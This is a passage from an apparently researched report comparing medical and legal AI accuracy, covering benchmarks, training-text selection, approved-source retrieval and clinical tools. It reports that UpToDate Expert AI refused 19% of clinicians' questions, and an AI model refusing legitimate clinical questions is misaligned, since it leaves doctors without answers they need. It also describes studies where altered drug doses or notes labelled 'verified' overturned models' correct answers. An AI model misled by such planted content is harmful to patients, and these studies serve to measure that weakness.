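*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the best models of any size. It used 2,756 cases, each with a reply from a verified physician, from four online medical communities in English and Chinese. AI models checked the physicians' advice against medical literature and turned it into a scoring guide for each case. A model gained points for including the right facts and lost points for errors, and more points were at stake where a mistake could endanger the patient.

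GPT-5.2 led the 38 models with 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 38.5% and Grok 4.1 with 28.3%. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. The paper concludes that general-purpose models "consistently outperform" medical ones, but Baichuan-M3 beat several well-known general models, including Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%).

These results are compatible with those in *Medmarks*. MedGemma 27B beat the Gemma model it was built on, but its win rate of 0.502 was far below the 0.663 of Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on the verifiable tasks. MedGemma 27B scored only 5.9% on LiveMedBench. Medical training can improve a model without making it the best available, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were much stronger to begin with.

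A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own computers may be limited to a model with 27 billion parameters, in which case a medical version is worth testing. A doctor who can use any online model has less reason to choose a specialized one.

The exact LiveMedBench scores may be unreliable. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and in a sample of 50 cases its scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with those of physicians, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On another medical test, HealthBench, Ren and colleagues found that the same answers from one small model scored 24.7% when GPT-4.1 graded them and 42.0% when GPT-4.1 mini did. GPT-5.2's lead over Baichuan-M3 is probably too large for grading to explain, but a difference of two or three points between other models may mean little.

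The mistakes on LiveMedBench also suggest a limit to what better medical text can do. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models. In 35–48% of them, the main problem was that the model failed to account for the patient's circumstances, such as another illness. In a further 22–32%, the model applied a guideline too broadly. Missing knowledge and invented facts each caused no more than about 8%. GPT-4.1 may have missed some factual errors, but if its classification is roughly right, cleaner textbooks would fix only a small share of the worst answers.

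### Teaching a model the text of the law

The case for selecting training text is stronger in law, because the exact wording of a statute matters and may appear on few pages. When the Alice AI team asked its base model for the text of articles in Russian statutes by number, the model reproduced them correctly in only 6% of cases. The team apparently ran this test before expanding its legal corpus, so the figure doesn't describe the released model.

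Web pages about law were mostly about criminal and international law, but Yandex's users more often asked practical questions, including ones about administrative law. A larger sample of the same web would have had the same imbalance.

To fix this, the team used AI classifiers to sort legal web pages by area of law, jurisdiction, type of source and quality. They also followed links to collect Russia's legal codes, split them into articles and identified those that had been repealed. A language model then wrote practical questions with detailed answers and explained the rules in the style of a textbook. The team checked the citations in this text, removed incorrect ones and left out laws no longer in force.

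In a small run, training on the new legal material raised the score on an expert law test by 5 percentage points. The original statutes and the machine-written questions and answers helped most consistently. The run tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from removing old laws or bad citations.

The released model scored 49.6% on the law test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored 40.5%. Both scores look low partly because the experts wrote questions about topics on which existing models made mistakes. Other experts reviewed the questions and answers and corrected about 20% of them.

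Yandex also ran a better-controlled experiment on its whole corpus. It trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, with the same architecture and settings, and changed only the mixture of text. The new mixture raised the law score from 38.0% to 44.7% and the medical score from 55.3% to 59.2%, and it improved all 13 measures in the comparison. This is good evidence that the choice of text matters. Both mixtures still relied heavily on web pages, so the experiment doesn't compare the web with a small verified collection.

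### Repeating facts in different words

How a corpus presents facts can affect a model's answers even when the accuracy of those facts doesn't change. In another experiment, the Alice AI team compared ways of training on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a test. Repeating the original pages gave a score of 59.5%. Combining them with rewritten versions and with questions and answers raised the score by 6.9 points. The source pages were the same each time, so the gain came from varied wording, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' work on small collections.

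In medicine, too, models trained on rewritten articles scored substantially higher than models trained on the originals. A carefully edited textbook licensed for training may therefore improve a model less than its publisher expects if the developer uses it only as printed. Any rewritten version would also need checking.

Adding more web pages can make a fact harder for a model to learn. Yandex's first set of rewritten pages worked well in short training runs, but the benefit shrank or disappeared when the team mixed them into a much larger corpus. The team thinks this happened because each useful fact had become a smaller share of the training text. It recovered the gains by rewriting about 30% of its larger collection of factual pages. This favors selection over size, although the team's solution was to add more machine-written text.

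### Filters and manual checks in LegalOne

Li and colleagues used several methods together to select training text for their Chinese legal models. They filtered web pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, using the same cut-off of 3. Hugging Face had trained that classifier on English pages, so it may not rate Chinese legal pages accurately.

Li and colleagues also dropped any document with a perplexity above 30. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and garbled pages tend to score high. The filter would catch a page of scrambled OCR text but probably not a single wrong number in a statute. The researchers did not separately test the effect of their manual checks on key fields.

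The researchers did test continued pretraining as a whole. They fine-tuned the same Qwen3 base models on worked legal examples, using the same method, with and without the 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The table shows scores on questions from China's legal qualification exam.

| Model size | Without continued pretraining | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 26.3% | 39.8% | 13.5 |
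| 4 billion | 46.0% | 53.8% | 7.8 |
| 8 billion | 52.6% | 56.4% | 3.8 |

The gain fell by roughly half each time the model's size doubled. On a second legal test, the gain fell similarly, from 12.3 points to 6.4 and then 4.6. Three sizes are too few to show that the benefit disappears in very large models, but the trend fits the medical results, in which stronger models gained less from specialized training. Part of each gain may also come from the additional training rather than the choice of text. The results can't rule this out, because no model received another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text for comparison.

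After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.4%, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5 and 65.3% for Kimi K2, a general model with about a trillion parameters. So a small specialized model can compete with much larger ones on one country's law, though this model's training included rewards for a directly relevant skill, reproducing statutes word for word.

After continued pretraining on domain text, the smallest model's score on a test of school-level math problems fell from 62.6% to 49.0%, while the largest model's score barely changed. This drop matters for legal work because lawyers calculate damages and deadlines.

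### Financial filings as training text

In finance, the closest thing to a large verified training corpus comes from company filings. For *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy (2024) downloaded every public filing from EDGAR, the database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They used software to extract and clean the text, which came to 159 billion tokens, or 111 billion after duplicates were removed. Less than 0.1% of the collection appears in C4, a widely used web corpus.

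Wang and Levy argue that filings are more factual than web pages because senior executives must certify them and companies can face penalties for false statements. Every filing also has an exact publication time, which could help developers separate current figures from old ones. *Specialized Data Could Improve AI*, published by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, compares a model trained on ordinary data to a financial adviser who learned from Reddit posts and tabloid headlines.

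The legal safeguards are weaker than independent checking because the executives who certify a report work for the company it describes. US law requires their certification for periodic reports, such as annual and quarterly ones, but not for every document on EDGAR. Annual and quarterly reports supply about 22.6 billion tokens, or a seventh of the collection.

Wang and Levy moved filings from companies with known frauds into a separate set of about 300 million tokens. The separate set covers only frauds that the SEC has found and acted on. They acknowledge that the remaining filings may follow the rules and still be "subtly misleading", since companies want to look good to investors.

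The researchers tested the collection by continuing the pretraining of two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, on a billion tokens from it. In one test, the models had to find names in financial agreements. In the other, they had to judge whether a news sentence was good or bad for a company's share price. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pythia improved from 0.72 to 0.73 on names and from 0.92 to 0.93 on news. Phi-1.5 improved from 0.71 to 0.74 on names and from 0.93 to 0.95 on news. The two models also produced less toxic text, by 33% and 18% respectively.

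These gains are small, and neither test measures whether a model gives correct financial facts. The agreements in the names test also came from SEC filings, so the models had been trained on the same kind of document and possibly on some of the same ones. Wang and Levy compared the trained models only with the originals, not with copies trained on another billion tokens of web text, so the results don't show whether the filings themselves made the difference. Results on general tests were mixed, and Phi-1.5 got worse at some tasks.

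BeanCounter is also limited by its size. According to Chicago Booth, Common Crawl has up to 15 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, so BeanCounter is only about 1% as large. Levy thinks BeanCounter could train a model like GPT-4o mini on its own but would be too small for the largest Llama models, though it could help in the final stage of their training. In practice, even this unusually large collection would mostly supplement web data.

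### How much human checking might add

None of these experiments compares a model trained on text as collected with the same model trained on that text after people have corrected it. That comparison would directly test whether human checking of a training corpus makes a model more accurate. The evidence that it does is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from experiments that changed the subject, style or quantity of the text along with its accuracy.

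For a rough estimate of how much correcting errors could help, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when its training text gives the right answer, and none when the text is wrong. If 1% of the relevant statements are wrong, correcting all of them would raise accuracy by 0.6 points. About 8% would have to be wrong for corrections to match the 5 points that Yandex gained on its law test.

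An 8% error rate seems unlikely for statutes copied from an official website last week, but it is more plausible for a collection with many repealed laws, old drug doses or badly scanned tables. Correct statements of the same facts on other pages would usually reduce the effect of errors, while copied or planted mistakes could increase it.

An ordinary benchmark would probably miss an improvement of 0.6 points, because chance alone can produce a gap of a couple of points between two equally good models on a 1,000-question test. A better test would ask only about statements that the checkers had corrected. If the model had learned the corrections, a few hundred questions would show a clear difference. Multiplying that difference by the share of statements corrected would give an estimate of the overall benefit.

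A publisher that already has both raw scans and corrected text could run such a test fairly cheaply. Until someone publishes one, developers have better evidence for choosing text from the right field and restating important facts than for paying people to proofread a training corpus.

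## Answering from approved sources compared with the open web

Limiting what a model may search is easier to test than changing its training text. Researchers can ask the same model the same questions twice, once with the whole web and once with only a short list of approved sites, a restriction that many studies call whitelisting. In the cleanest test so far, approved sites raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the researchers had written the questions from guidelines on those same sites.

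### A controlled test in neurology

Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. Sonar and Sonar-Pro ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, but Sonar-Pro could take in more sources. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering. All three searched the open web by default. The researchers also ran them with the search limited to aan.com, the website of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), and neurology.org, the home of its journals.

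The 130 questions came from AAN guidelines. Half asked for a fact and half described a patient. The researchers put each question to each version four times, all on one day in March 2025. Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements. "Inaccurate" meant incomplete or slightly mistaken, while "wrong" included anything potentially harmful.

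| Model | Correct with open web | Correct with approved sites | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 17.7 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 7.9 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 7.9 |

The researchers also tested the medical search tool OpenEvidence, which scored 82.5%, but it uses a different model as well as different documents. Within each row of the table, the model, questions and graders stayed the same, so the restriction is the only likely cause of the gain. All three gains were statistically significant, though Sonar-Pro's only narrowly.

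Masanneck and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit most, which is true in percentage points. However, the restriction removed a similar share of each model's imperfect answers: 45% for Sonar, 39% for Sonar-Pro and 42% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. If the same proportion held, a model already 95% correct on the open web would gain about two points. Three models from early 2025 are weak evidence that the proportion holds for other models.

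Restricting the sources hardly changed the two stronger models' share of outright wrong answers. A correct answer scored 2 points, an inaccurate one 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average rating equals 1 plus the share correct minus the share wrong. Both models' averages rose by 0.08, the same as the rise in their share of correct answers, so the share of wrong answers must have stayed about the same. The restriction mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones, which helps a doctor, but less than removing the dangerous answers would. Sonar's share of wrong answers fell by about a third from 11.7%.

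The paper also reports that restricting the search halved the variation between repeated answers. The figures in its text don't quite support this because they compare different models. Ratings varied on 32.5% of questions for Sonar with the open web and on 13.3% for Sonar-Pro with approved sites.

### Fewer bad pages or an easier search

An approved list can keep unreliable pages away from the model, and it can make the right page easier to find because the search covers fewer pages. To look for the first effect, the researchers labeled every cited source as professional (journals, official guidelines and professional societies) or nonprofessional (news sites, blogs and general health portals).

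When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, the odds of a better rating were half as high. Halving the odds would lower an 80% chance (4 to 1) to 67% (2 to 1). Citing an AAN page or journal roughly doubled the odds. AAN citations were also associated with better ratings for Sonar-Pro, but neither type of source made a significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

These are correlations, and a hard question might lead a model both to cite a blog and to answer poorly. The pattern would fit a stronger model recognizing and ignoring bad pages. But Sonar-Reasoning-Pro gained eight points from the restriction, so either the citation analysis missed a real effect or the list helped mainly by making the guideline easier to find. In the second case, a better search engine might provide much of the same benefit without a list.

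### Questions written from the approved pages

The experiment's main weakness is that the approved sites were bound to contain the answers. The questions came from *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025). The three neurologists chose 13 recent AAN guidelines, picked five points from each and wrote two questions about each point. In the formula from the first section, this sets coverage at or near 100%. In practice, a neurologist might ask about a rare disease with no AAN guideline, or a drug the Academy has not yet reviewed.

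The grading also favored the approved sites, because the neurologists judged answers against the AAN guidelines. A model that searched the open web could lose marks for following a European guideline with a different but defensible recommendation.

Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer three replies, none of which settles the matter. First, they had partly reworded the guidelines' text in the questions, but rewording only makes an answer harder to find and does not remove it from the site. Second, no model came close to a perfect score, which shows only that models sometimes fail to find or understand a page. Third, they say OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader collection, but its score of 82.5% was closer to the two stronger models' scores with the open web than to their scores with approved sites. If anything, that suggests that the match between questions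 and sites mattered.

A rough calculation shows how much coverage the approved sites would need. Suppose Sonar-Reasoning-Pro answers 89% of questions correctly when the sites cover them and 60% when they don't. The 60% is what GPT-4o scored on these questions without any documents. If c is the share of questions covered, the restricted version matches the open web's 81% when

0.89c + 0.60(1 − c) = 0.81

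which gives c ≈ 0.72. The two sites would therefore have to cover about 72% of real questions for the restriction to pay off. If the model scored only 40% on uncovered questions, they would have to cover about 84%. The calculation assumes that open search works equally well on both kinds of question. Two websites might cover that much of what the AAN publishes guidelines on, but probably not of everything neurologists ask.

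### What an unbiased question set would look like

An unbiased test would start from real questions, such as a random sample of what neurologists typed into a search tool over several months, before anyone drew up the approved list. Specialists would then write the answers using any source they trusted, noting where good guidelines disagree. Once the answers were written, researchers would check which ones the approved sites contain. They would report separate scores for covered and uncovered questions, along with the share of each.

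Each model should answer every question without search, with search limited to approved sites, and with search of the open web. Graders should count refusals separately from errors. The sample should also include some facts that changed recently, such as the higher Wegovy dose, because old pages and the model's memory are both likely to be wrong about them.

If the approved list corrected 12% of answers and made another 4% wrong, such a test would need about 190 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point difference. It would need more to give separate results for questions the list doesn't cover.

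Masanneck and colleagues propose a simpler check, keeping the AAN questions but approving only European neurology guidelines. If accuracy still rose, good sources in general would be helping. If the gain disappeared, much of it had probably come from matching the questions to the site. Graders would have to accept legitimate differences between American and European advice.

A system can also prefer an approved list of sources without being limited to it. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compares two versions of a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. One answers from the service's own collection. The other searches the web and is told to prefer a list of trusted sites, but may use others. The researchers left the service's own site off that list so that they could judge the other sources the system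 chose. This approach keeps the web's coverage but relies on the model to judge whether an unlisted page is good enough.

### Guidelines compared with no documents at all

Several other medical studies report much larger gains from trusted documents, but they compare a model that has the right guideline with one that has nothing to consult. In the earlier study by Masanneck and colleagues, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 60% to 87% when it could search the 13 guidelines, and its wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. A Llama-based model with open web search answered 67% correctly. Because the two systems used different models, the gap between 87% and 67% can't be attributed to their sources alone.

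*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 85 questions about two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, answered 20.0% correctly from memory and 57.6% with the guidelines. The best model with access to them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.6%. The guidelines contained the answers, but the researchers traced 80% of the wrong answers to retrieval problems, such as confusing passages about surgery with passages about stents or retrieving tables that had become unreadable. A plain keyword search found the right passage for 82.0% of test questions, slightly more often than the best method based on meaning (78.4%).

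Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a more careful design in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer, with and without access to it. Access raised accuracy by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained only 0.36 and GPT-5 only 0.30, and neither of these two gains was statistically significant. Invented or false content appeared in 42% of answers without the guideline and 4% with it, and the rate fell sharply for every model.

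Strong models still seem to need the guideline to be accurate. On a second set of 25 questions, it raised DeepSeek's score by 1.24 and GPT-5's by 0.64, both statistically significant gains. The strong models had little room to improve on the first set because they scored above 4 without the guideline.

The grading also calls for some caution. The expert graders were not supposed to know which answers came from a model with the guideline, but they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The figures above therefore come from another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, which was not told which answers had used the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues point out that its agreement with the experts can't prove that it was unbiased, since the experts may have been biased themselves. They could largely rule out that the AI grader simply favored longer answers, because answers with the guideline were much shorter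 (264 words on average, against 484).

All three studies, like the tests on state labor statutes described earlier, provide good evidence that a model should look up a guideline instead of relying on memory. They don't show whether the model needs an approved list, because a model that searched the web might have found the same guideline. The closest to a direct comparison is the first round of the oral cancer study, which included two systems built on GPT-5. One had the guideline and scored 3.80 out of 5, and the other searched scientific literature and scored 3.50. The difference was not statistically significant, and the graders could probably tell these systems apart too.

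### Which medical collection works best

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of medical collections in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, using MIRAGE, their new set of 7,663 questions. They gave GPT-3.5 passages from PubMed abstracts, StatPearls (articles for practicing clinicians), 18 medical textbooks or Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy when search results were combined in the same way throughout.

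| Collection | US licensing exam questions | Questions from PubMed research | Average of all five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 36.0% | 60.7% |
| PubMed | 64.7% | 67.2% | 69.7% |
| StatPearls | 65.1% | 30.6% | 56.6% |
| Textbooks | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.7% |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 31.0% | 59.1% |
| All four | 66.6% | 67.4% | 71.6% |

On exam questions, the choice of collection made almost no difference. On research questions, PubMed nearly doubled accuracy, because the questions came from papers in PubMed. Textbooks lowered accuracy by more than five points on the same questions, although they are probably the most carefully edited of the four collections. Careful editing doesn't help when a collection lacks the answer, and the passages that the system retrieved instead seem to have led the model to wrong answers.

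Xiong and colleagues recommend PubMed as the only single collection that helped on every question set. With the search method in the table, though, it slightly lowered accuracy on two of the three exam sets. The data better support their other recommendation, which is to combine all four collections. That combination included Wikipedia, so it also counts against the idea that a smaller, purer collection is always safer.

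MIRAGE did not test the open web, but *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) did in a similar comparison, again with GPT-3.5. On US licensing questions, accuracy was 67.0% with a medical collection and 66.3% with web search, a gap small enough to be chance. On the PubMed research questions, it was 68.5% with the collection and 60.2% with web search. Without any documents, GPT-3.5 scored 61.5% on the licensing questions and 36.7% on the research questions, so web search also helped, especially on the research questions. As in the neurology experiment, the medical collection had its clearest advantage on questions that came from the collection.

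GPT-3.5 is far behind current models. Kim and colleagues, whose experts found most retrieved passages irrelevant, repeated the comparison with somewhat newer Llama models and an improved search. Only the combined collection helped on every type of question. Using only Wikipedia lowered accuracy on published clinical cases, as did using a collection of textbooks, StatPearls and clinical guidelines.

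### How a true passage can lower accuracy

An accurate passage from an excellent source can still make an answer worse. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant sentence to each of a set of US licensing exam questions. One question described a boy with a urinary infection and asked what kind of virus was responsible. In the added sentence, the patient jokingly compared the twists of a detective story to single-stranded DNA. The joke led GPT-4o to choose a single-stranded DNA virus, which was wrong.

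Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of distraction. Models that did better on the original questions were generally harder to distract. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. The test was harsh because the researchers had GPT-4o write each distracting sentence around one of the wrong answer choices, and they put it in the patient's story instead of a retrieved document.

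In a second experiment in the same paper, closer to real retrieval, models received passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook that any approved list would include. The passages were selected for their similarity to the question. Most models did worse, with changes ranging from a 10.3% loss to a 1.9% gain. The passages were on related subjects but often didn't help answer the question, and the models may have given them too much weight.

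Kim and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by having the model draft an answer and searching with that draft, which helped find evidence the original question would have missed. They also trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. Together, these changes beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did no better than without retrieval. GPT-5.4 remained about one point below its unaided score, a gap that could be due to chance.

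The improved system could still search for the wrong disease. In one case, its draft attributed a child's illness to parvovirus, so it searched for parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. Restricting the search to better sources would not have helped.

These tests use exam questions and published cases, and a strong model already knows most of the answers. As Kim and colleagues note, the tests rarely involve new guidelines, local hospital rules or a patient's own records, which the model knows nothing about. So the results support letting a strong model answer some questions without searching, but they don't justify removing its access to documents.

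### When the passage is false

A list of approved sources should help most when some of the available documents are false. How much it helps depends on how easily a false document changes a model's correct answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on six subjects. They asked models each question without a document, then again with a document whose answer they had changed. For 249 of the questions, the documents were drug pages from UpToDate with altered doses.

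When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's false value 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the model's answer was wrong and the document was right, both followed the document about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from wrong ones, not just less likely to follow documents in general.

The models were less likely to accept an implausible value. In the test, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When given a page that listed 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When the page listed 300 mg, it answered 20 mg. A misplaced decimal point that multiplies a dose by ten may therefore be less dangerous than a small error that leaves the dose believable. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong value when they had been less confident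 in their own answer, which suggests that they are most vulnerable to errors about rare facts.

The formula in the first section assumed that every false passage leads to a wrong answer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o kept its correct answer 33% of the time when shown one altered document, and Claude Opus did so 59% of the time. If 7% of passages were false, as in the invented example of the open web, GPT-4o would lose about 5% of the answers it knew and Claude Opus about 3%. If only 0.1% were false, the loss would be negligible for both. Both models date from 2024. With four more documents per question, the models adopted the false value less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

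### Whether newer models still need a list

Models could search the whole web safely if they judged sources well. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) suggests that they do rank sources, but partly by signs of status. The study gave 13 models conflicting statements from different kinds of source. Eleven preferred both types of institution in the test to both types of individual, which should generally favor a regulator over a forum post. But all the models also preferred statements with a named source to those without one, and popular sources to less popular ones. Popularity is a poor guide in medicine or law, where the current rule may be in an obscure government notice.

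In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a single note, attributed to a verified source, that endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. Notes that sounded more authoritative overturned more answers.

He also tested whether this was just the tendency to agree with the user. In three families of open models, he found a pattern of internal activity associated with trusting a source. When he removed it, the models followed the false note 65 to 80 percentage points less often. Removing a similar pattern associated with the user had much less effect on their trust in sources. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as easily misled by a document labeled "verified".

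This finding supports using an approved list, because anyone can write "official guidance" on a web page, and if a model relies on such words, someone else has to decide which pages it sees. But the approved documents then all carry the same authority, including any that are out of date. If a developer marks every page from an approved site as verified, the label could make a repealed rule more persuasive to the model. It would be safer to show the model when someone last checked the page and what they checked.

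Neither study measures how often current models make mistakes when they search the real web. The most useful next step would be to repeat the neurology experiment with models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, using questions that were not based on the approved sites. Stronger models may well have less need for a list of approved sources on common questions, since they know more and are harder to distract, but they have less of an advantage on questions about a dose approved last week.

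Masanneck and colleagues suggest letting software choose a new list of sources for each question, based on the medical field and the kind of user. This could solve much of the coverage problem, because a question about a rare infection would no longer have to go to two neurology sites. The software would still have to judge sources, but it could choose them from a directory of a few thousand sites, which people could realistically review.

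## Clinical tools compared with general-purpose models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are products that combine a model, a search system and a set of documents. In June 2026, two studies compared such products with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. Differences in the questions, the graders and how researchers collected the answers could explain much of the conflict. Neither study shows whether the clinical tools' documents made their answers better or worse.

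### General-purpose models ahead at NYU

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June, Vishwanath and colleagues compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all three of which had access to search. UpToDate Expert AI is built on the reference work that UpToDate's editors maintain.

Two of the three tests used public questions. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, which uses health conversations and scoring guides written by physicians, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

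The third test, the most informative, used 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU's private version of GPT while caring for patients. Three physicians from a panel of twelve rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary shown with ordinary search results.

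Physicians could add a note when they gave a low rating. The researchers later sorted 101 of these notes by type of problem, leaving out refusals. The table gives the average ratings and the four most common problems. Both come from the study's *Peer Review File* (the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies).

| System | Average rating | Factual errors | Incomplete answers | Safety omissions | Disorganized answers |
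|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

OpenEvidence averaged 2.84 for clarity, the lowest of the six systems. The researchers described its correctness as comparable and attributed the low clarity mark to poor communication rather than a lack of knowledge. If its overall rating is a simple average of the four measures, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Had it also scored 3.37 for clarity, it would have trailed Claude by 0.15 points overall instead of 0.28.

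The notes also suggest that omissions were a bigger problem than false statements. Across all six systems, physicians complained of missing content or safety information 88 times, and of factual errors or unsupported claims 24 times. These counts are rough because the notes were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards. Physicians may also notice a missing warning more easily than a wrong number. Still, correcting the documents would probably not have fixed most of the answers these physicians disliked.

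Physicians also flagged answers they considered harmful or that contained invented information. The systems did not differ significantly on either measure. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because serious errors are rare and the test had only 100 questions. If one system gave one harmful answer and another gave three, chance could easily explain the difference.

### What UpToDate's refusals mean

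UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions. Google's AI Overview refused 6%, and the other four systems refused 1–3%.

These refusals may account for much of UpToDate's low rating. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate averaged about 3.68 on the questions it answered, slightly above Gemini's overall rating. If the average leaves refusals out, its answers averaged 3.17. The notes contain about as many complaints about UpToDate's answers as about those of GPT-5.2 and Claude, which fits the first possibility better. But UpToDate may also have answered the easier questions.

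The refusals helped only if they prevented enough wrong answers. UpToDate declined to answer about 17 more questions per hundred than the general models did. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as a refusal, refusing at that rate is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one wrong answer per 600 questions or so. A test of 100 questions is far too small to show whether the refusals prevented that many.

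### How peer review changed the study

The physician ratings were a response to peer review, as the first version of the study relied on MedQA and HealthBench alone. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had graded the answers, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the best performers. The reviewer also pointed out that general models might have seen both sets of questions in training.

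Vishwanath and colleagues added the 100 questions that had never been public. For HealthBench, they replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same general models they were testing. The reviewer still saw a conflict and asked them to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence. They agreed, and they describe HealthBench as supplementary in the final text.

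The public tests also compared products from different dates. The researchers first tested the clinical tools on those questions between September and November 2025, but they tested the general models in February 2026, including a version of GPT-5.2 released in December 2025. For the private questions, they tested all the systems in February.

Another reviewer mentioned NOHARM, a test of the safety of medical recommendations, on which a specialized model narrowly beat the best general one. After the study appeared, Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati published a comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison* (2026). Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, cite it as questioning the study's conclusion because the benchmarks were limited. That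 objection applies most strongly to MedQA and HealthBench. The 100 private questions are closer to real practice, but they are still a narrow sample because they come from one hospital system.

### OpenEvidence ahead in a larger survey

Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, but not UpToDate, against Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The general models again had web search. The 620 main questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. An AI model lightly rewrote each question to remove identifying details. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty judged which of two identically formatted answers was better on five measures. The survey was completed by 149 physicians from 36 states.

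OpenEvidence led on every measure. Each lead is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost, so a system that wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties the rest leads by 25 points. OpenEvidence's lead of 24.7 points on accuracy doesn't mean that 24.7% more of its answers were correct, because physicians could prefer one of two correct answers or the less mistaken of two wrong ones.

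Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5, for example, in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. They saw no difference in the other 40%. Many of OpenEvidence's wins were slight, and its overall lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points when the researchers counted only ratings of "much better" or "much worse".

OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was 38.8 points, for the quality of its sources. The physicians in that analysis saw the answers without citations. They could notice when an answer mentioned a guideline by name, but they couldn't see the full list of sources, so this rating is weak evidence about the documents themselves. Among physicians who did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead was larger, at 59.3 points on sources and 35.7 on accuracy. The citations may have helped them recognize good answers, or may have revealed which answer came from OpenEvidence.

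Answer length explains some of the physicians' preferences but not OpenEvidence's first place. Physicians generally rated longer answers more accurate and complete, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one. It also led by 22.6 points among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, compared with 33.8 among those with one.

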